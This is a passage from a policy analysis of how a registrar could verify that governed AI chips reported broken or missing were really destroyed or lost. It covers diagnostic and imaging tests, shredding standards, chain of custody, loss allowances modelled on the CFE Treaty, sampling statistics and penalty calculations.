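| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Power-on diagnostics** | Memory errors, missing processor units, wrong results | Faults that appear only under heavy load |
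| **Electrical measurements** | Short circuits, missing voltages, broken connections | Many faults inside the processor |
| **Thermal imaging** | Hot spots caused by a short circuit | Faults that produce little heat |
| **X-ray** | Cracked solder joints, missing or misplaced parts | Most transistor faults |
| **Ultrasound imaging** | Gaps and peeling layers inside the package | Electrical faults with no physical gap |
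| **Opening the package and using a microscope** | Damage to the circuits themselves | Anything the opening process destroys |

A diagnostic may take minutes, while opening and studying a chip's package can take a specialist laboratory days. Laboratory work therefore makes sense only when the chips are valuable or the pattern of claims is suspicious.

If the unit starts and passes a long test, the examiner knows that it is not beyond repair, but if it fails to start, the examiner knows only that it did not work on that equipment. A better-equipped workshop might still fix it, and the owner may have disabled the board on purpose. Testing the processor on a board known to work would settle many of these cases, but moving it from one board to another is delicate and can damage it.

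The registrar should measure the accuracy of its tests before relying on them. It could give examiners a mixture of healthy and broken chips without telling them which is which. Even if the examiners correctly recognised all of 100 healthy chips, the true rate at which they declare healthy chips dead could still be as high as about 3 percent. At that rate, dishonest owners would soon learn which faults fooled the examiners.

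X-rays may be more useful for catching fakes than for diagnosing faults. Silicon is fairly transparent to X-rays, but solder and metal wiring show up clearly. An examiner could compare an X-ray of a dead chip package with one of a genuine package and notice a missing memory stack or the wrong pattern of connections. This would help with chips that cannot sign a report, although a carefully made counterfeit built on genuine parts might still pass.

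#### What the examiner could learn

In arms control, "managed access" means limiting what inspectors see while letting them answer their question. With chips, the owner mainly wants to protect its data and operations, and the maker wants to protect the chip's design.

The data is the smaller problem, since a GPU's main memory (DRAM) loses its contents without power. The US National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) accepts one hour without power as enough to clear DRAM. The permanent memories on the board keep their contents. The manual suggests asking the manufacturer for a "statement of volatility", which lists the memories in a product that lose their contents when the power goes off. With one statement for each GPU model, owners would know what they could safely hand over.

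Diagnostics can reveal more about the owner's operations. Besides error counts and running time, Nvidia's nvidia-smi tool can report the serial number of the GPU's chassis and its slot. An examiner with enough of these reports could work out part of the data centre's layout. Testing the GPU on a neutral machine would avoid this, because the report would then identify the examiner's chassis instead of the owner's. The machine could also limit what the examiner sees to the GPU's identity, a pass or fail result and a broad fault category.

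Images of the package might reveal how the maker connects its processor and memory. To keep this secret, the maker could take the images itself and let the examiner see only a comparison with a genuine chip. But then the examiner would have to trust the maker's equipment. To address this, the examiner could choose the reference chip from ordinary stock and occasionally slip in a known fake. The case for hiding the images is weaker for chips already on the open market, since a rival can buy one and X-ray it, than for unreleased designs and custom chips that a company never sells.

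A signed report needs the least protection because it proves the chip's identity without exposing the private key. It still lists firmware and settings, so a cautious owner could install standard firmware before the check.

### Is it destroyed for good?

The treaties required owners to destroy the parts that were hardest to replace. In an AI chip, those are the processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and the stacks of memory beside them in the package.

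The rule should require the destruction of every die in a chip. Nvidia's B200 has two dies, and Alpay and Alpay's timing tests show a group of 74 processor units on each. If the rule required only the destruction of "the processor", an owner could comply by destroying one die and still have half the computing hardware.

It is less clear whether the memory must be destroyed too. New START let owners keep a missile's upper stages because only the first stage counted. By the same reasoning, a chip rule could let owners keep the memory if only processors were scarce. But advanced memory can also limit how many AI chips a manufacturer can build, and separating it from the processor takes skilled work. Destroying the whole package is simpler and leaves the examiner with less to check.

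To destroy a chip, the damage has to go through the silicon, because removing the dies from the package would only disassemble it, like taking a missile apart at its joints. Soviet crews could weld the rear of an SS-23 launcher vehicle back on, but nobody can practically rejoin a broken die, because a huge number of microscopic wires would have to line up again.

Minor damage is less certain to disable a chip. Manufacturers routinely sell processors with some faulty units switched off, so a broken corner may not make a die useless. The rule should require breaks across every die and every memory stack.

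Of the parts owners could salvage, a bare board needs the most care, because someone could use its serial number to give another chip a false identity. The registrar could let listed repairers reuse boards, but only after recording that the original processor is no longer attached. Otherwise, the examiner should cancel the board's number and keep or deface the label.

#### What official destruction standards cover

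Governments already have standards for destroying electronics, but they exist to protect data. The main American guide for civilian agencies is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. It removed most instructions for particular techniques and refers users to the IEEE 2883 standard, NSA specifications or another standard their organisation has approved. A chip agreement could not simply require destruction "to NIST standards", because the guide no longer specifies how to do it.

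In the July 2025 draft of the revision, NIST lists disintegrating, incinerating, melting, pulverising and shredding as ways to destroy media. It advises against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because modern devices store so much information in a small area. It also warns that bending, cutting or making a hole in the media may leave parts readable in a laboratory.

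The NSA manual is stricter and more specific. For most solid-state devices, it requires either incineration above 500°C or a disintegrator from the agency's evaluated list. It leaves the particle size for these devices to that list. The manual's 2-millimetre figure applies to magnetic tape.

Neither set of rules requires a check that the device can no longer calculate. A GPU's main memory could pass the NSA's one-hour rule while the GPU still worked perfectly. The temperature in the 500°C rule is also far below silicon's melting point. That heat would wreck the package and probably the chip, but the rule was not written to guarantee this.

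Conversely, a cracked processor may be permanently useless for AI while a fragment of a storage chip on the same board still holds readable data. An owner with secret data might therefore have to meet both standards.

#### Drilling, crushing, shredding and melting

| Method | Effect on the chip | What the examiner can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drilling** | Breaks whatever is under the drill | Number and position of holes | Can miss a die or memory stack |
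| **Crushing** | Cracks brittle silicon | Visible breaks | Some parts may survive inside the package |
| **Shredding** | Cuts the whole package into pieces | Largest particle size | Debris no longer shows which chip it came from |
| **Melting** | Destroys all the circuits | What went into the furnace | Needs a very hot furnace, usually elsewhere |

Shredding to a fixed size is probably the best general method. The examiner does not need to know where each die is, and can sieve the debris and put any oversized pieces back through the shredder.

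The right size for shredded pieces depends on the smallest part that must not survive whole. An H100's processor die covers 814 square millimetres, the area of a square about 28.5 millimetres on each side. A memory stack is roughly 10 by 11 millimetres. A shredder that left 50-millimetre pieces, the size the NSA allows for monitor screens, could let an entire processor die through. With a 5-millimetre limit, the processor die would end up in at least 33 pieces (814 ÷ 25) and a memory stack in at least five.

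A 2-millimetre limit would mean cutting the die into more than 200 pieces, but would add little if the only aim were to stop the chip from calculating. It would mainly help owners who also had to protect data. The registrar should review the limit for each new generation of chips, because a package made from many small dies would have to be broken into smaller particles.

Drilling or crushing could still be useful as a first step. An examiner could watch a press break each package at the data centre, and a lorry could then take the pieces to a central shredder. The broken chips would be worth much less to a thief during the journey. Melting makes most sense after shredding, when a recycler recovers the metals.

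#### Keeping custody until the chip is in pieces

After a chip is shredded, an examiner can confirm that silicon was destroyed but not which chip it came from. Even a perfect identity check is therefore of little use if someone can swap the chip between the check and the shredding.

The simplest safeguard is to check the chips' identity and destroy them in the same room on the same day. If each identity check took five minutes, a large site's monthly batch of 83 dead chips would take just under seven hours. The examiner could check each chip and watch it enter the machine before picking up the next, so no chip would have to leave the room after its check.

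If the chips have to be moved to a shredder, they need a sealed container and a record of everyone who handles it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes video surveillance of AI chips in storage and in transit to detect tampering, along with inspections of chips that inspectors choose by their identifiers. Both ideas would work for broken chips awaiting destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secure enclosures that detect tampering with working chips, and a simpler version could be used to transport broken ones.

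If a seal arrives broken, the examiner should identify every chip in the container again. This is straightforward for chips that still start. For dead ones, the examiner may have only an engraving and old records, so dead chips should travel as little as possible after their identity check. If the second check fails, the entries should stay open even if the owner later destroys the chips.

Ordinary disposal practice makes this kind of record hard to keep. The NSA manual tells users to remove labels before destroying a device, process devices in bulk where feasible and mix the debris. These steps make it harder to recover secrets, but they would also remove the evidence that links a registered chip to its remains. For governed chips, the examiner should record the labels before they are removed and keep each batch separate until someone has weighed and sieved it, after which the debris can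 be mixed.

The destruction certificate should list each chip by identifier rather than by weight or pallet. It should also give the seal numbers, the method, the particle size, the time and the names of the witnesses. The registrar could keep the video and a small sample of the debris for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and let a recycler take the rest. A laboratory could check whether the sample contained the right kind of silicon, but could not match it to a particular chip.

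The manufacturer could then revoke the destroyed chip's certificate. If a GPU later used that identity for attestation, the verifier would detect a problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes automatic warnings when a registered chip reports use from an unexpected region, and the same system could flag any signal from a chip on the destroyed list. But revocation would not stop a hidden chip from running on a private network, because no verifier there would check its certificate.

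## How many unexplained losses to allow and how many chips to examine

An examiner can test only the chips that an owner hands over, and laboratory tests take too long to run on all of them. The registrar therefore has to decide how many missing chips to accept and how many of the submitted chips to examine closely. Both numbers depend on how many chips an honest owner would lose. The calculations here assume one owner with 100,000 registered chips.

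### A year of losses among 100,000 chips

The best public evidence on permanent failures comes from Delta, the University of Illinois system. Cui and colleagues report that its staff replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days because they would not start, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. The annual replacement rate was 0.36 percent for the A100s, 0.82 percent for the H100s and 0.45 percent for both together. Because there were only six failures, the true combined rate could be from about 0.2 to 1 percent a year.

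The example uses 1 percent, the top of that range. Delta's A100s were busy 51 percent of the time and its H100s 41 percent, and chips in a large training cluster are probably used more heavily. The second-hand cluster that Cao and colleagues built had a failure rate of 0.8 percent, but that figure is based on a single failed GPU. A registrar who used Delta's combined rate would expect 450 failures a year instead of 1,000.

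No operator appears to publish how many dead chips it cannot find. The example assumes that one in fifty goes missing, for instance when a courier loses a parcel or a technician throws out the wrong board. This figure excludes large thefts and fires, which the registrar would investigate one by one.

| Quantity | Chips a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported broken** | 1,000 | 1 percent of 100,000 |
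| **Missing** | 20 | Guess: 2 percent of broken chips |
| **Produced** | 980 | The rest |

### What a 1.5 percent allowance would permit

The CFE Treaty let a state take credit for accidents up to 1.5 percent of its ceiling in each category. The same percentage of 100,000 chips is 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 that break in a year. The owner could declare all 1,000 missing without showing anyone a broken chip, and the allowance would still cover another 500 losses.

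The period an allowance covers matters as much as its percentage. CFE's 1.5 percent cap applied once, to a 40-month reduction period, so it averaged 0.45 percent a year. If a chip registry renewed the same allowance every year, the owner could write off 7,500 chips in five years without showing any of them to inspectors.

Fifteen hundred chips are enough to train a large model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, gives the speed of an H100 as 10^15 operations a second. A B200 is rated at about 2.25 times that. If training runs at 40 percent of the rated speed, 1,500 B200s could perform about 4.3 × 10^25 operations in a year (1,500 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds). Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so the hidden chips could repeat that training in 11 months. 7,500 chips could do it in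 a little over two months. That model is far behind the best ones now, but the same chips could also run newer models that somebody else had trained.

The 1,500 chips would also be hard to find. They are equivalent to about 3,400 H100s, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000. If the allowance were yearly, a single site holding all the chips would pass that level in the third year, but the owner could avoid this by splitting them among several buildings.

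Even a small allowance adds up across many owners. If owners of ten million B200s all had a 1.5 percent allowance, they could write off 150,000 chips in one year, equal to about 340,000 H100s, without breaking any rule. For comparison, Epoch AI's count of chips alleged to have been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025 is almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and most of those allegations have not yet been proven in court.

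### A percentage, a fixed number or no allowance

An allowance for missing chips should start from the number lost honestly, which in the example is 20 a year. An allowance of 30 would leave some room for bad luck. The registrar could set the allowance as 0.03 percent of an owner's chips or as a fixed number for every owner.

| Owner's chips | Expected missing a year | Allowance at 0.03 percent | Fixed allowance of 30 |
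|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0.02 | 0 | 30 |
| **100,000** | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| **1,000,000** | 200 | 300 | 30 |

The fixed number is far too generous to the small owner, who could lose almost a third of its chips without explanation, and far too strict for the largest. It would also give a company a reason to split into subsidiaries, since ten subsidiaries would be allowed 300 unexplained losses together. A percentage removes that incentive but allows the small owner no unexplained losses.

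The CFE treaty combined percentages with fixed numbers. Its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* let a state put 1 percent or eight items on display, whichever was greater. A state could also use up to 2.5 percent of its tank ceiling as ground targets, and up to 50 self-propelled guns, whatever the size of its army. For chips, the registrar could allow each owner unexplained losses of 0.03 percent or one chip, whichever was greater, and treat companies under common control as one owner.

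A large owner could manage with no allowance for unexplained losses. Each missing chip would still count toward the owner's total, so the owner couldn't replace it. After five years, the owner would have lost about 100 chips this way, or 0.1 percent of its capacity. But a university with eight GPUs would lose an eighth of its capacity if a courier lost one, so the allowance matters mainly to small owners. Banning unexplained losses would also tempt an honest owner to hand in another dead chip under the missing chip's number.

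A small yearly allowance with a longer-term limit seems the better compromise. The registrar could accept 30 missing chips in any one year but no more than 120 in any five years. An honest owner who expects to lose 100 chips in five years would exceed the five-year limit about 2 percent of the time. An owner that used the full 30 every year would reach that limit after four years.

### How many produced chips to examine

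Some of the 980 chips presented could still be fakes. Every chip would get a quick identity check before shredding, but X-rays and trials on a test board take longer, so the registrar would use them only on a random sample.

Suppose a share *f* of the produced chips are false. A chip drawn at random is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* chips drawn at random are all genuine with probability roughly (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false chip is therefore roughly 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

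In two years the owner would produce about 2,000 chips. If 100 of them were false, *f* would be 0.05, and an examiner who drew 60 chips would have a chance of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent, of drawing at least one false one. The same arithmetic applies to audits of computer records. In an example from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), an auditor who checks ten of 1,000 blocks of data has a 65 percent chance of catching someone who has tampered with 100 of them.

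Smaller frauds need much larger samples.

| False claims among 2,000 chips | Chips to examine for a 95 percent chance of drawing one |
|---|---|
| **100** | 58 |
| **20** | 277 |
| **10** | 517 |
| **1** | 1,900 |

These figures account for the pool shrinking as each chip is examined. The simpler formula ignores this and gives larger samples, such as 598 chips instead of 517 for ten false claims. Sampling will probably catch an owner that cheats on a large scale but could easily miss one that cheats once.

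#### When the test makes mistakes

The formula assumes that the examiner recognises every false chip. If the test catches only 80 percent of them, each draw exposes a false claim with probability 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04. The chance of catching at least one in 60 draws then falls from 95 to 91 percent, and the examiner would need to draw 74 chips to restore it to 95 percent. If the test caught only half the false chips, the examiner would need about 119.

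Larger samples help only if the examiner's misses are independent. If the owner has found one kind of replica that always passes the X-ray, all 100 false chips may be of that kind, and the examiner could check every one without detecting any. Registrars should therefore vary the tests and keep some secret.

False alarms are the bigger problem for honest owners. Suppose the test wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine dead chips, perhaps because heat has warped the package. An honest owner who has 60 chips tested has a 70 percent chance of at least one alarm (1 − 0.98^60). The cheating owner has a 97 percent chance, counting both true and false alarms. An alarm alone would give the registrar very little evidence of whether an owner was cheating.

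A second test on the flagged chips solves most of this problem. If it also gives a false alarm 2 percent of the time, for reasons unrelated to the first test's errors, the honest owner's chance of having any chip fail both tests drops to about 2.4 percent. If the second test confirms 95 percent of the false chips that the first one caught, the cheat's chance of exposure falls only from 91 to 90 percent. The second test also adds little work, because examiners would use it on only three or four chips out of 60.

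### When missing chips exceed what chance explains

The registrar can't X-ray missing chips, so it has to judge them partly by their number. If chips go missing independently and at a steady average rate, the yearly total follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* losses when the average is λ is λ^*k* × e^−λ ÷ *k*!. With an average of 20 losses a year, an honest owner will lose more than 30 chips in about 1.3 percent of years and 40 or more in about one year in 20,000, so 30 is a reasonable allowance.

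A result above 30 should lead to questions rather than penalties, because if the registrar oversees 200 owners of this size, about three honest ones will exceed 30 each year by chance.

The test's power depends on how many false losses a cheating owner reports. In this table, the owner adds them to however many chips really go missing that year.

| False losses added in a year | Chance that the total exceeds 30 |
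|---|---|
| **0** | 1.3 percent |
| **5** | 11 percent |
| **10** | 44 percent |
| **20** | 99 percent |

A test on the total number of broken chips would be much weaker, because nobody knows how many failures to expect. Chance alone would rarely push an expected 1,000 failures above about 1,075. But if this owner's chips fail at Delta's rate, only 450 will break, and the owner could add 550 false reports before its total exceeded the expected 1,000. Assuming a high failure rate to be fair to honest owners therefore lets dishonest owners file more false reports without being noticed.

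#### Bad batches, heat and fires

Chips are often lost in groups. If a courier loses whole servers of eight chips each, the same average of 20 chips a year means only 2.5 incidents. An honest owner would then exceed 30 missing chips in about 24 percent of years, compared with 1.3 percent if chips were lost one at a time. Losing a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 system, which holds 72 GPUs, would put the owner over the limit. The registrar should therefore count incidents as well as chips, and investigate any large incident separately. The Poisson model gives almost no chance of losing 2,000 chips in a year, but a fire could destroy that many, and inspecting the building could easily confirm the cause.

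Failures group together too. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to just seven servers, while independent faults would have hit nearly 37 different servers. A chip's failure rate also changes over its life. According to *AIReSim* (2026), which describes a simulator for AI clusters, defects cause many failures when hardware is new or old, and failures in between are mostly random.

A defective part can greatly increase the number of chips a site replaces, as happened with Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. At a failure rate of 1 percent a year, about 187 of its 18,688 GPUs would have failed permanently each year. By early 2017 its operators had replaced about 8,500, some of them before they failed, after a defective resistor began to disable the boards. A registrar who relied on the Poisson model would have accused them of fraud on a huge scale. *GPU Lifetimes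 on Titan Supercomputer* also found that reliability depended on how well the machine carried heat away, so two honest sites with different cooling could have different failure rates.

Comparing similar sites is the best protection against this mistake. Suppose nine other data centres installed the same chip in the same quarter. If each also has three times the usual number of failures, the owner's 3,000 broken chips probably came from a bad batch. If the others have about 1,000 each, the owner needs to explain the roughly 2,000 extra failures.

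The sites being compared have to be alike in chip model, age, cooling and workload. Meta already tracks hardware swaps and training failures on its AMD and Nvidia fleets with the same measures, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). The training-failure rate of its new AMD chips has more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed early problems. Anyone who compared those chips in their first months with a mature Nvidia fleet would have mistaken these early problems for a suspicious excess of failures.

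The manufacturer's warranty records can provide another comparison. Warranty Week (2026) reports that Nvidia's warranty claims rose from 0.17 percent of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90 percent in the fourth. These percentages cannot replace a failure rate because they measure money rather than chips, but a rise that large would be a reason to check for a common defect before suspecting individual owners.

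Comparing sites with one another fails if they cheat together. A government could tell all its companies to report the same number of false losses, and each would look normal beside the others. The other side would have to compare them with sites in a different country.

### A patient cheat and the chips nobody produces

An owner that understands these tests would report few false losses. Falsely reporting five chips missing each year would hide 25 chips in five years, with an 11 percent chance of prompting questions in any one year. But with about 100 real losses over the same period, the total would exceed the five-year limit of 120 about two times in three. Falsely reporting only two a year would hide ten chips with about a 15 percent chance of exceeding that limit, which would make the owner hard to distinguish statistically from an honest one with bad luck.

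A small allowance for unexplained losses does little damage, because even 25 hidden B200s cannot train a large model in any reasonable time. If the allowance were 1,500 chips a year, a country could hide about 7,400 over the same period without giving anyone grounds to question the losses.

Cheating slowly works less well when the owner has to hand over false chips. Suppose the owner includes ten false chips in the 980 it hands over each year, and the registrar examines 60 of the 980 with the test that catches 80 percent of false chips. The owner has a 39 percent chance of being caught in the first year and a 92 percent chance over five years, because the registrar examines a new sample each year.

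But inspectors can sample only the chips that the owner presents. A cheat who expects close examination will therefore prefer to report chips missing rather than broken, just as START gave owners a reason to call a wreck "lost". A tight allowance for unexplained losses prevents most cheating of this kind, and checks on chips listed as working can catch some of the rest.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose one such check. Officials would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country. Officials would return the chips afterwards and could lend the owner spares in the meantime. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add little work for data centres, which already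 swap out failed GPUs.

If the owner had secretly sold 500 of its 100,000 chips, about 600 requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The owner might reply that the chip had broken or disappeared the day before. A loss first reported after a request should therefore count as a failure to produce the chip, unless strong evidence supports it. If the owner had reported the loss months earlier, the chip would no longer be on the list of working chips and would not be requested.

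Other estimates of how many working chips to check vary widely because they assume different frauds. ChinaTalk published an estimate that 5,000 random inspections a year would give more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips to China on the scale of a supercomputer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* calculates that the same confidence would take 58,000 to 580,000 inspections, assuming 2.5 billion chips in the world and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them. For comparison, it estimates that the International Atomic Energy Agency examines about 140,000 items a year. In all these calculations, finding a fraud takes more checks when it involves a smaller share of the chips.

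### What cheating pays and what examination costs

An owner's expected profit from a false claim depends on the value of the hidden chips (*V*), the chance of being caught (*p*) and the penalty (*F*). If an owner who is caught also loses the chips, the expected profit is (1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *F*. This is negative when the penalty exceeds *V* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

A value of $50,000 a chip is reasonable for a rough calculation. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Aarne and Grunewald, estimates that $2.50 of monitoring a year is 0.005 percent of a chip's price, which implies a price of $50,000. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running GB200 systems costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year. A rack of 72 GPUs draws about 130 kilowatts, so each GPU costs roughly $15,000 a year, or $45,000 over three years. A buyer who could not get chips legally might pay more.

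| Fraud | Value of hidden chips | Chance of being caught | Penalty that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 false chips among 2,000 produced, 60 examined** | $5 million | 90 percent | About $550,000 |
| **5 false losses in one year, allowance of 30** | $250,000 | 6 percent | About $4 million |
| **1,480 false losses in one year, allowance of 1,500** | $74 million | Near zero | No realistic amount |

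The 6 percent figure holds only if half of all investigations into excess losses find the truth, which may be optimistic. The second fraud is a twentieth the size of the first, but it needs a penalty about seven times as large because the registrar is so unlikely to prove it.

Besides fining an owner, the registrar could suspend replacements for a year. The owner's 1,000 chips that failed during that year would then go unreplaced for an average of six months each. At $15,000 of computing per chip per year, the owner would lose about $7.5 million. That would be enough to deter the first two frauds if the owner cared only about money. It would not deter a government that wanted hidden chips for a military project, so against a state the registrar has to rely more on raising the chance of detection.

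Examining chips costs little compared with their price. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially at a central site. If an inspector costs $200,000 a year with travel and equipment, a basic check costs about $200 a chip, and checking all 980 produced chips costs $196,000. Laboratory tests on 60 of them, at a guessed $2,000 each, would add $120,000. The total is about $3.20 a year for each registered chip.

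Aarne and Grunewald estimate a similar cost, $2.50 per chip per year, for a different service: inspections to detect diverted chips. They estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips, concentrated on the larger sites, would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. Private auditors accredited by the Bureau of Industry and Security would do the inspections, because the bureau makes only about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled exports. Both services together would cost the owner in the example about $570,000 a year, slightly more than the price of 11 chips.
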